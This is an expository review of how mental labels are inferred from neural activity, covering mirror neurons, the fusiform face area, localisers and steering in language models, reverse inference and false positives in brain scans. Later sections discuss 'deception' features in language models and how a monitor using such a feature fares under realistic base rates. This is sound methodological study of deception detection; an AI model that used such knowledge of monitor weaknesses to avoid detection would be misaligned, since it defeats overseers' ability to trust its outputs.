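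The double response is hard to explain away as the monkeys tensing their own hands while they watched, or as the cells responding to the sight of the monkey's own hand. Gallese and colleagues found no activity in four hand and mouth muscles while the monkeys watched, and none of 49 neurons in primary motor cortex fired. All 14 of the cells they tested in the dark still fired when the monkey grasped. None of these controls tested whether the monkey understood what the experimenter was doing.

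### From a response to "understanding"

*Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996), from the same group, proposes that the activity "represents" the observed action and that this representation is the basis for understanding it. On this account, a monkey knows what it is doing when it grasps food, so if seeing another's grasp produces the same activity, the monkey can recognise the action through its own ability to perform it. The paper also suggests that the mirror system might have been a starting point for language, because watching actions activates a part of the human frontal lobe that overlaps with Broca's area, which is important for speech.

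The list had grown by 2007, when *Mirror neuron system* (Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007) linked the cells to social cognition, language, empathy, the ability to work out what others think, and psychiatric disorders. One popular extension, the "broken mirror" theory, attributes the social difficulties of autistic people to a faulty mirror system. Most of the human evidence came from brain scans, so researchers also had to infer a mental process from activity in a region. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded single neurons with mirror responses in epilepsy patients, but the cells were in other areas, including the hippocampus.

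### Hickok's eight objections

In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans* (2009), Gregory Hickok first objected that nobody had shown that monkeys understand actions less well without mirror neurons. When researchers had temporarily inactivated F5, the monkeys grasped clumsily, but no one had tested their understanding. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* also argues that an experiment has to measure understanding separately from the firing, because treating the firing as a sign of understanding is circular.

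Hickok also suggested that neurons in the superior temporal sulcus, a visual region, might provide understanding of actions without the motor system. These neurons respond to many seen actions but not to the monkey's own movements. His third objection was to the motor cortex control. A 2007 study did find mirror responses in primary motor cortex, so motor activity during observation might just be preparation for the monkey's own next movement.

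Two more objections concerned applying the monkey findings to people. Human motor areas respond to mimed and even meaningless gestures, whereas the monkey cells respond only to actions involving an object, so the two systems may differ. People can also understand an action without activating these areas. In one scanning study, a silent film of a barking dog produced no detectable response there, although the viewers presumably knew what the dog was doing.

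The most direct evidence comes from patients with apraxia, who can't carry out familiar actions correctly although they are not paralysed. Gioia Negri and colleagues (2007) asked 37 stroke patients to show how to use common objects, to imitate gestures, and to recognise the objects and gestures. Across the group, patients who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognising gestures, as the mirror theory predicts. But some individuals recognised the objects and gestures even though they could not use the objects or imitate the gestures properly. The group correlation could arise because large strokes damage neighbouring regions together. The individual cases are harder to reconcile with the theory, because they show that a person can recognise an action without being able to perform it.

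A defender can reply that such a patient may have lost a later stage of movement control but kept their mirror neurons. Hickok therefore argued, in his seventh objection, that damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, where the human equivalent of F5 should be, did not reliably impair recognition of actions. The evidence in 2009 was mixed, but Solène Kalénine and colleagues (2010) studied 43 patients and linked poor recognition of actions to damage further back, in the temporal lobe.

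Finally, Hickok rejected the extension to speech. Many people with severe damage around Broca's area can barely talk but understand most words. Chinchillas can learn to tell "d" from "t", though they can't pronounce either.

### Learned associations

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes explains mirror neurons as a result of learned associations, with no special purpose. A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps something, so the neurons that command a grasp are active at the same time as those that respond to the sight of one. This strengthens the connections between them. Another individual's hand looks similar enough to activate the same connections. If Heyes is right, neurons that command a movement should come to respond to any sight that regularly accompanies it, even one that doesn't match the movement.

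Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007. When people watch someone's index finger move, a magnetic pulse to their motor cortex produces a larger twitch than usual in their own index finger. They trained volunteers to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After training, watching an index finger move increased the twitch in the volunteers' little finger. The volunteers presumably still knew which finger they were watching, but the study did not test that.

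This is good evidence that learning can shape mirror responses, but it doesn't show what they are used for. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons may develop through association and then contribute to understanding. Similarly, people learn to link letters with sounds and then use those links to understand text.

### The defence, and an assessment in 2022

Later experiments give defenders better evidence than the original recordings did. In 2001 Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues hid the end of a grasp behind a screen. About half of the mirror neurons they tested still fired if the monkey had seen food placed there, but not if it knew there was nothing behind the screen. The cells therefore respond to more than a moving hand, although a learned association that includes the remembered food would produce the same result. John Michael and colleagues (2014) used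 magnetic stimulation to disrupt the hand or mouth area of people's premotor cortex. Disrupting the hand area mainly impaired recognition of mimed hand actions, and disrupting the mouth area mainly impaired recognition of mouth actions. This supports the use condition for the region, but the stimulation affects all the cells there, not just mirror neurons.

Giacomo Rizzolatti, who led the Parma group, and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia replied to the patient evidence in 2010. They accepted that people can recognise actions by other means, but argued that only mirror neurons provide understanding "from the inside". *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* objects that this changes the definition of understanding without adding an experiment. The reply would be stronger if it named a task that patients fail if they can still recognise actions but lack understanding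 from the inside.

Heyes and Catmur reviewed the next decade of research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022). They concluded that mirror areas help distinguish movements, such as one grip from another, but do not help infer intentions. They found strong evidence for a role in copying body movements, and evidence that the motor system helps people distinguish speech sounds in noise. Studies had failed to support the broken-mirror theory of autism. Heyes and Catmur advocate the learning account, so their review is not neutral, but it gives mirror areas a larger role than Hickok's objections might suggest.

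A hypothetical experiment could separate the accounts. Researchers would train a monkey to place an object whenever it sees someone grasp one, and to grasp an object whenever it sees someone place one. The monkey would then watch an experimenter reach into a box, either to leave a raisin or to take one out. If the monkey understands the action, it should search the box only after the experimenter leaves a raisin.

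| Account | Do the cells' visual responses swap? | Where does the monkey search? |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn matching of seen and performed actions | No | The right boxes |
| Learned, and the basis of understanding | Yes | The wrong boxes |
| Learned, and useful only for details such as grip | Yes | The right boxes, but it confuses grips |
| Learned, with no role in recognition | Yes | The right boxes, with no confusion |

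The second row would also meet the error condition, because the cells would be in the "grasping" state during a placing action and the monkey would act on the mistake. If the responses did not swap, the experimenters would have to silence the cells instead.

The 1996 recordings are consistent with the explanations in all four rows. Evidence supports a psychological label only if it matches what we would expect under that label and not what we would expect under its closest rival. Researchers now give similar labels to features in language models, and two recent studies rely heavily on them.

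### "Deception" features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and then asked about any direct experience. The models claimed to have such an experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. After control prompts, six of the seven almost never did.

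The claims of consciousness might be role-play. To test this, Berg and colleagues used SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They gave the model the same instruction and asked whether it was conscious, while suppressing or amplifying two to four of the features. They did this by adding a negative or positive multiple of the features' directions to the model's activity. The model answered yes in 96 per cent of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16 per cent when they amplified them.

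So adding certain directions makes "yes" rarer. If those directions represent deception, then the model claims experience when it is less able to lie. Berg and colleagues don't conclude that the model is conscious, but they suggest that it may be role-playing when it denies experience. To support the "deception" label, they report that the model truthfully answered 44 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with the features suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified. This comparison alone can't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less truthful.

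A simpler explanation is that the features help to produce the stock denials of experience that companies train into chatbots. Berg and colleagues reply that suppressing the features did not make the model produce other content it is trained to avoid, such as violent text. Suppression also produced no claims of experience after the control prompts. This is evidence against the idea that suppression simply removes the denials, but it is also hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression makes the model more honest. If the denials after control prompts were role-play, suppression should have reduced them. Berg and colleagues could say that only the self-focus prompt creates an experience to report, but then the denials after control prompts are honest. They also acknowledge that the model may be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as pretence, in which case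 suppressing deception would not stop the imitation.

Questions with known answers would separate the two explanations, if asked after the same self-focus prompt.

| Situation | Prediction if the features control deception | Prediction if they control stock denials |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | Suppression increases "yes" | Suppression increases "yes" |
| "Can you feel your feet?" | Still "no" | Suppression increases "yes" |
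| The model has a password and instructions to deny it | Suppression makes it admit the password | It still denies having one |

Only the first row resembles the published experiment, and there the predictions are the same.

### A "global workspace" in Claude

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain human consciousness. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

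They looked for internal states that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity affects the final layer at the same and later positions in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the list of activities and t is the position. J, combined with the model's output weights, gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Adding activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activity.

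Their experiments mostly swap one direction for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction inside the model, it answered 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. In another test, they split each hidden intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the part outside changed it in 28 per cent. The rate for the outside part fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

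When Gurnee and colleagues swapped a model's representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, which suggests that this task did not depend on the swapped representation.

These results meet the information and use conditions better than anything in the mirror neuron literature. The name "global workspace" also implies that the directions belong to one system, with competition for entry and a common broadcast, and it suggests a link to consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience and say they have not found the theory's full architecture. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations*, accept the name but distinguish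 three claims: that the model has some privileged representations, that these form one unified stream, and that the stream has the structure the theory describes. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and inconclusive for the second. The method selects directions for their effect on later words, so many of them should have wide effects even if they have little else in common.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, proposed sharper tests. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either fades or triggers a sudden, widespread response, which they call ignition. Their paper *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) suggests looking for the same all-or-none switch in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input codes for two countries in varying proportions. Activity in early layers followed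 the proportions smoothly, but from 38 per cent of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other. However, the jump also appears in the layer's activity as a whole and is only somewhat sharper in the J-space. Any network that has to settle on one of two familiar words might show a similar jump.

Competition for capacity is a better test. Dehaene and Naccache point out that if capacity is shared, holding one idea should make it harder to hold another. Researchers could ask the model to keep one, two or four countries in mind while it answers the question about the spider. If there is a single workspace, each extra country should weaken "spider" in the J-space and lower accuracy, even though countries have nothing to do with legs. If the model instead has many separately useful directions, keeping other animals in mind should interfere, but keeping countries in mind should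 not. Gurnee and colleagues found that holding a concept in mind moderately reduces performance in arithmetic. That favours shared capacity, but more complicated instructions could have the same effect. The test therefore also needs a condition in which the model reads the same list of countries without having to remember it.

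## The fusiform face area: from a brain region to a function and back

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, as researchers did with the human mirror system, is safer the more they already know about what the region does. They know an unusual amount about the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to anything else they have tested.

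### Finding the region first, then testing it

Some people can no longer recognise faces after a stroke, so neurologists had long suspected that part of the brain specialises in recognising faces. *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex* (Allison, Ginter and colleagues, 1994) reported on 24 patients with electrodes on the surface of visual cortex. Faces produced a voltage change that cars, butterflies and scrambled faces did not. The change occurred only at small sites, whose locations varied from person to person.

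This variation is a problem for brain scans, because a small region can blur away when researchers average many brains. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, therefore located the region separately in each person, with a procedure now known as a functional localiser:

1. Scan a person looking at faces and at common objects, and mark the voxels in the fusiform gyrus that respond significantly more to faces. Kanwisher and colleagues found such a region in 12 of 15 people.
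2. Keep those voxels fixed, scan the same person looking at new kinds of picture, and measure the average signal in the marked region.

The new pictures were chosen to test other explanations of the first result. Five people took the first two tests, and another five took the last two.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Intact and scrambled two-tone faces | The region responds to simple patterns of light and dark |
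| Faces and houses | It responds when people see many members of one category |
| Faces with the hair hidden, and hands | It responds to any part of a human body |
| The same pictures, while looking for repeats | Faces merely attract more attention |

The region responded more to faces in every test. Its signal rose roughly 2 per cent above resting level for faces, and less than half as much for most other pictures. The second scan matters because some voxels chosen for their high response to faces will have responded strongly by chance, which would inflate any effect measured in the same data.

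Whether a region appears selective for a category also depends on the comparison. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, found that flowers activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides when they appeared among meaningless pictures, but not when they appeared among other objects. A researcher who had made only the first comparison might have concluded that the region was specialized for flowers.

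### Expertise and distributed patterns

Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed that the region handles any category whose members a person has learned to tell apart at a glance. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces but hardly anyone on hands, so the tests above can't separate the two ideas. In 1999 Gauthier's group trained volunteers for several hours to recognise "greebles", a family of invented creatures, and found that the face area responded more to greebles after the training. A year later they reported a stronger response to birds in birdwatchers and to cars in car enthusiasts.

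Defenders of the face account reply that faces still produced a much larger response than birds or cars, even in the experts. Experts probably also pay more attention to the things they love, and attention raises the signal in much of visual cortex. In their 2006 review, *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel conclude that face perception has its own cortical network, shared with few if any other functions. However, in 2012 Rankin McGugin and colleagues, including Gauthier, used finer scans and still found an expertise effect. People who were better at telling cars apart had stronger responses to cars, even in highly face-selective voxels.

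James Haxby and colleagues (2001) raised a different objection. They scanned six people looking at eight kinds of picture, including faces, cats, houses and shoes, and split each person's data in half. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern of activity for shoes in one half resembled the pattern for shoes in the other half more than the pattern for cats. Of these comparisons, 96 per cent were correct, where guessing would give 50. When they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared, 94 per cent were still correct.

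So there is also information about faces outside the face area. But these patterns meet only the information condition. A voxel that responds to anything round would help tell faces from chairs, whether or not the brain uses that response to recognise anyone. Haxby's result is evidence against the face account only if later stages of processing use the wider pattern, and a scan can't show whether they do.

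### Face patches and electrical stimulation

A scan also can't show whether a voxel responds more strongly to faces because all of its neurons do or because only some of them do. In 2006 Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues scanned two macaques to find regions that respond more strongly to faces, called face patches, and recorded from single neurons in the largest. They found that 97 per cent of the neurons that responded to pictures were strongly face-selective. The human and monkey regions may not correspond exactly, but the result shows that a face-selective signal can come from tissue made almost entirely of face-selective neurons.

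Evidence for the use condition comes from electrical stimulation. Allison and colleagues found that stimulating the face sites often left patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces, although this result alone might reflect a problem with names. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the fusiform face sites of a patient who was looking at his doctor. The patient said the doctor's face had warped into somebody else's. Other objects appeared to change much less or not at all, and he reported no change when the experimenters only pretended to switch on the current.

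Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017) reported a result closer to the error condition. When they stimulated face-selective sites in another patient, he saw parts of a face on whatever he was looking at, including a box and a ball. The region was active without a face present, and we can call this an error without relying on the region's own activity, because the patient could tell that the face did not belong there. As with magnetic stimulation, the result applies to the region and not to any one cell. Very few patients have had electrodes in the right place.

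As Hu and colleagues point out, knowing that a region is causally involved in seeing faces does not tell us what it computes. They cite Le Chang and Tsao (2017), who described each face as a point in a space with 50 dimensions of shape and appearance. A typical face-patch neuron's firing rose steadily along one direction in that space and hardly changed along directions at right angles to it. Chang and Tsao could therefore construct two different-looking faces that produced the same response in a given cell, which should not be possible if the cell were dedicated to one person. From the responses of about 200 cells, they could reconstruct the face the monkey had seen.

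### Single and double dissociation

Brain damage provides another test. When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It is weak evidence for separate systems, because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose a single visual system has a capacity of 100, and recognising faces takes 80 while recognising objects takes 50. An injury that reduces the capacity to 60 will impair face recognition and spare object recognition. No injury to this system can impair object recognition and spare face recognition, so a second patient who recognises faces but not objects would rule out this explanation. The opposite impairments in the two patients form a double dissociation.

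After strokes left him unable to recognise most people, a patient known as W.J. took up farming and learned to tell many of his sheep apart by their faces. C.K., who had suffered a head injury, recognised faces as well as healthy people did but struggled with everyday objects. He could see the face in a painted portrait made of vegetables without noticing the vegetables. He had collected toy soldiers but could no longer tell them apart. Both cases are hard to reconcile with a single system for expertise, because damage to it should have stopped W.J. from learning to recognise his sheep, while C.K.'s intact face recognition would suggest that he could still distinguish his soldiers. But their injuries were too widespread to show which parts of the brain each ability depends on.

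A double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial network that had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, and found that some lesions impaired concrete words more while others impaired abstract words more. Researchers who examine many patients and publish the most striking cases may also find two patients with opposite patterns of impairment by chance.

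These objections are easier to answer in artificial networks, because researchers can make the same lesion in several copies of a network and report all the results. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to recognise both faces and objects, then ranked its units by their importance to each task. In the later layers, removing the units ranked highest for either task mainly impaired that task. Nobody had built this separation into the network, so it can arise from learning alone. Networks also separated other categories from objects to varying degrees, which suggests that faces are not unique in this respect.

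### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied a localiser from neuroscience directly to language models. Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions by comparing activity for sentences with activity for strings of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave ten models 240 of each and ranked all the units at the output of every layer by how much more active they were for sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1 per cent is 1,310 units out of 131,072. They then ablated these units, or the same number of random ones, and tested the models on three collections of grammar and language tasks. Averaged over the ten models, their scores out of 100 were:

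| Share of units ablated | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing its language units, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

The table shows that the selected units matter much more than random ones, but not that they matter specifically for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its instructions, so it fails every task presented in words. The results therefore don't show even a single dissociation, whereas people with damage to their language regions can often still do arithmetic.

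*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation of the damage. Language models contain a few outlier units whose activity is up to 20 times that of others in the same layer. A method that selects units by large differences in activity is likely to include these outliers, and setting them to zero could disrupt almost anything the model does. Random units are a poor control because a random 1 per cent will include few outliers. A better control would be units with equally large activity that are not selective for sentences.

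Other localisers have worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in demanding reasoning, by comparing hard and easy sums, and units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs. Only some models gave the expected results. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the "belief" units reduced accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 82 to 77 per cent, while ablating random units reduced it to 47. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 16 models and more tests. Overall, ablating the selected units impaired performance no more than ablating random ones, and on one mathematics test ablating the least active units impaired it most. Ablating units from the arithmetic localiser impaired performance on belief questions more than ablating units from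 the belief localiser did.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing random units matched the overall errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, just as well as disturbing units chosen by a localiser did. A damaged model's resemblance to a patient is therefore little evidence that the lesion hit the model's equivalent of the patient's injury.

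### A stronger test in larger models

The best evidence for specialised units in language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. They paired each problem with a slightly different one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated a unit's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that unit. If a unit's activity is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and the score for the right answer rises by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in activity, the estimate is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

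They then took the top 0.1 per cent of units for one task, replaced the units' activity with its value on the partner problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task, but never on the task used to choose the units.

| Domain of the chosen units | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
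| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each domain's units mainly affect that domain, so every pair of domains shows a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. These results may differ from Jamaa's because of the method. Han and colleagues used resampling, which avoids the unnatural zeros, and selected units by their estimated effect instead of their activity. They also used the wide layers of the MLPs, where the axes are privileged.

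The word "modular" still suggests a cleaner separation than Han and colleagues found. Two tasks in the same domain had an overlap of 12.9 per cent, which is the number of units they share divided by the number in either set. If the sets are the same size, the tasks share only about 23 per cent of their units. The figure for tasks in different domains is about 6 per cent. Tasks in one domain may also share units because they call for similar answers. Units that promote numerals, for example, would matter for both sums and computer code. Han and colleagues controlled for similar wording in the questions. They also found that in the older GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning problems, only language was separate from everything else. Varying the form of the answers would be a useful further check.

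Other measures give less consistent results. Hanna and colleagues compared the connections that five smaller models used for ten tasks. Pairs of grammar or vocabulary tasks shared hardly more connections with each other than with tasks such as recalling capitals, although the connections for one grammar or vocabulary task did work better on other tasks of that kind. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found that different types of grammatical agreement do share units. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), ablating units selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while ablating units selective for English had no clearly selective effect in 12 of them. Ranking the units differently reversed this asymmetry, so it reflects the ranking method as much as the models.

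### Reverse inference

All of this evidence runs from a known task to activity in a region or a unit. Researchers often argue in the opposite direction: the region is active, so the person must be engaged in the process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference and used Bayes' rule to work out how strong it is. If R means that the region is active and L that the person is processing language,

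P(L | R) = P(R | L) × P(L) / [P(R | L) × P(L) + P(R | not L) × P(not L)]

The probability that a person is processing language, given that a brain region is active, depends on how often the region is active during language tasks, how often it is active during other tasks, and how likely language processing was without that evidence. Poldrack took the first two figures for Broca's area from a database of published brain-scan comparisons.

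| | Broca's area active | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 19.1 per cent of the language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5 per cent of the others (199 of 2,353). If the probability of language was 50 per cent beforehand, activity raises it to 69 per cent. If it was 10 per cent, activity raises it only to 20 per cent. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.3 in both cases, which is weak evidence from what is probably the best-known language region in the brain.

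The counts are rough because they depend on which experiments people had published and how the database classified them, and a comparison labelled "other" may still have involved some language. A smaller region, located separately in each person, would probably give stronger evidence. But some popular claims rely on far less selective regions. In 2011 a newspaper article argued that people love their iPhones, citing as evidence that the sound and sight of the phone activated the insula. Poldrack and other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies. Even if love activated it every time, its activity could raise the odds of love by a factor of only about three.

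Reverse inference can work when the region is selective and there are few alternatives. In 2000 Kathleen O'Craven and Kanwisher asked people to imagine either a face or a place. An observer who saw only the signals from the face area and a region that responds selectively to places could tell which they had imagined about 85 per cent of the time. The observer knew that these were the only two options, but the possibilities are rarely so limited outside an experiment.

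### "The deception feature is active"

Someone monitoring a language model makes the same inference when they conclude from an active "deception" feature that the model is deceiving. To justify it, they need to choose the feature on one set of examples and test it on another, as with the face area. They also need a dissociation. Suppressing the feature should reduce deception but leave the model able to write a story about a swindler, while suppressing a feature for fiction should impair the story but leave deception unchanged.

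Finally, they need base rates. Suppose the model deceives in 0.5 per cent of its responses, and the feature is active in 90 per cent of those and in 5 per cent of honest ones, such as thrillers and advice about fraud. Among 100,000 responses, 500 are deceptive and 450 of them activate the feature, but so do 4,975 of the 99,500 honest ones. Of the 5,425 responses that activate the feature, 450, or 8.3 per cent, are therefore deceptive. The table shows how this percentage changes with the assumptions. All of these rates are invented.

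| Deceptive responses | Feature active when deceptive | Feature active when honest | Probability of deception if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 82% |

The first row resembles a typical laboratory test, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. The third row applies the same feature to ordinary traffic, where most of its alarms are false even though, at 18 to 1, it is much stronger evidence than activity in Broca's area.

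To fill in the second column with real figures, researchers need responses that they know to be deceptive from evidence other than the feature, so they need a definition of deception for a language model. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that researchers have mostly looked for the internal parts involved in deception, and have done less work on what should count as lying or when a model is capable of it. The third column is easier to measure but requires a large sample. If 0.5 per cent of responses are deceptive, most alarms will be correct only if the feature is active in fewer than about 0.45 per cent of honest responses. A test on 100 honest responses could easily produce no false alarms even if the true rate were 2 per cent.

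## The dead salmon scan: false positives from standard analyses

Researchers have to find a feature before they can measure its false alarms. They usually search thousands of voxels or units for one whose activity correlates with, for example, faces or deception, and some will appear to correlate by chance. The best-known demonstration of this is a brain scan of a dead salmon.

### Sixteen active voxels

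In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, with rests in between, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. For each voxel, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during the rests and calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the photographs had no effect. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels.

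Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster in the fish's brain cavity. The later journal version by Bennett and colleagues also describes a smaller cluster in the spinal column. No active voxels remained when they applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

We should expect about 8 false positives (8,064 × 0.001), but the scan produced 16. If the voxels were independent, 16 or more would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. But Bennett and colleagues had smoothed the images, as is usual, by blending each voxel with its neighbours, so one chance fluctuation could push several voxels over the threshold together. They also filtered out slow drift in the signal but did not correct for the remaining similarity between successive measurements, which can make p-values too small. A similar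 problem is central to the dispute about action-value neurons in the striatum.

The salmon scan shows that an uncorrected analysis can find brain activity in noise, but not how many published findings are false positives of this kind. Bennett and colleagues checked five journals for 2008 and found that 347 of 490 brain-scan studies, or 71 per cent, had corrected for the number of tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had. Researchers who did not correct usually relied on a fairly strict significance threshold and a minimum cluster size. These offer weak protection against false positives. In simulations of pure noise, a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels produced at least one "active" cluster almost every time.

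### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 8,064 independent tests at a threshold of 0.001, it is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9 per cent. The simplest way to reduce it to 5 per cent is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.000006 for the salmon. This is stricter than necessary for brain scans, because the signals in neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated. Bennett's group used a method that accounts for the image's smoothness.

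The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher reports. To keep it at 5 per cent, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the kth of m tests a limit of 0.05 × k/m. They then find the last p-value that is within its limit, and accept that result and all those before it. Here is an invented example with ten units:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
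|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.030 | above 0.2 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without correction, five units pass the 0.05 threshold. Four pass when the false discovery rate is controlled at 5 per cent, and two pass with the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.005 for each unit. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search for units to investigate further, where a few false positives among many real results do little harm. When there is no real effect, as in the salmon, every discovery is false, so controlling the false discovery rate also limits the chance of reporting any discovery to 5 per cent.

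Both corrections discard some real but weak effects. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends outlining the regions that pass the threshold while still showing the rest of the brain, with weaker results fading out. In the paper's example, a task seems to activate only the right side of the brain until the faded results reveal a similar, weaker response on the left.

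### Scans of people at rest, and seventy teams

A correction can also fail because it relies on a wrong assumption about noise. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people as if they came from task experiments, so any effect they found was false. The standard software should have found a false cluster in 5 per cent of the analyses, but with some settings it did so in up to 70 per cent. The similarity between voxels falls off more slowly with distance than the software assumed, so large clusters arise by chance more often than it allowed for. Tests of single voxels did not have this problem, and a stricter initial threshold greatly reduced it for clusters.

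Researchers also have to make many reasonable choices before they apply a threshold. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses using the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. No two teams used the same procedure, and on average a fifth of them disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis had support. However, Taylor and colleagues point out that the teams' results look much more consistent when the maps include effects below the threshold. Much of the disagreement arose when teams reduced similar maps to yes-or-no answers.

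### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Researchers also need new data to measure how strongly the voxels they have found respond, which is why the face-area experiments used a second scan. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call using the same data for both steps "double dipping". A simulation with 1,000 units that produce nothing but noise, with a standard deviation of 1, shows how much this can inflate an effect:

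1. Draw ten random responses to faces and ten to houses for every unit, and subtract the average house response from the average face response.
2. Keep the ten units with the largest differences.
3. Average the differences of those ten units.
4. Draw new responses for the same ten units and average the differences again.

The differences in step 1 centre on zero, with a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45. The top 1 per cent of a bell curve averages about 2.65 standard deviations above the middle, so step 3 gives about 1.2. A researcher who forgot the selection would calculate a standard error of 0.45/√10 = 0.14 and conclude that the effect was more than eight standard errors from zero. Step 4 gives roughly zero.

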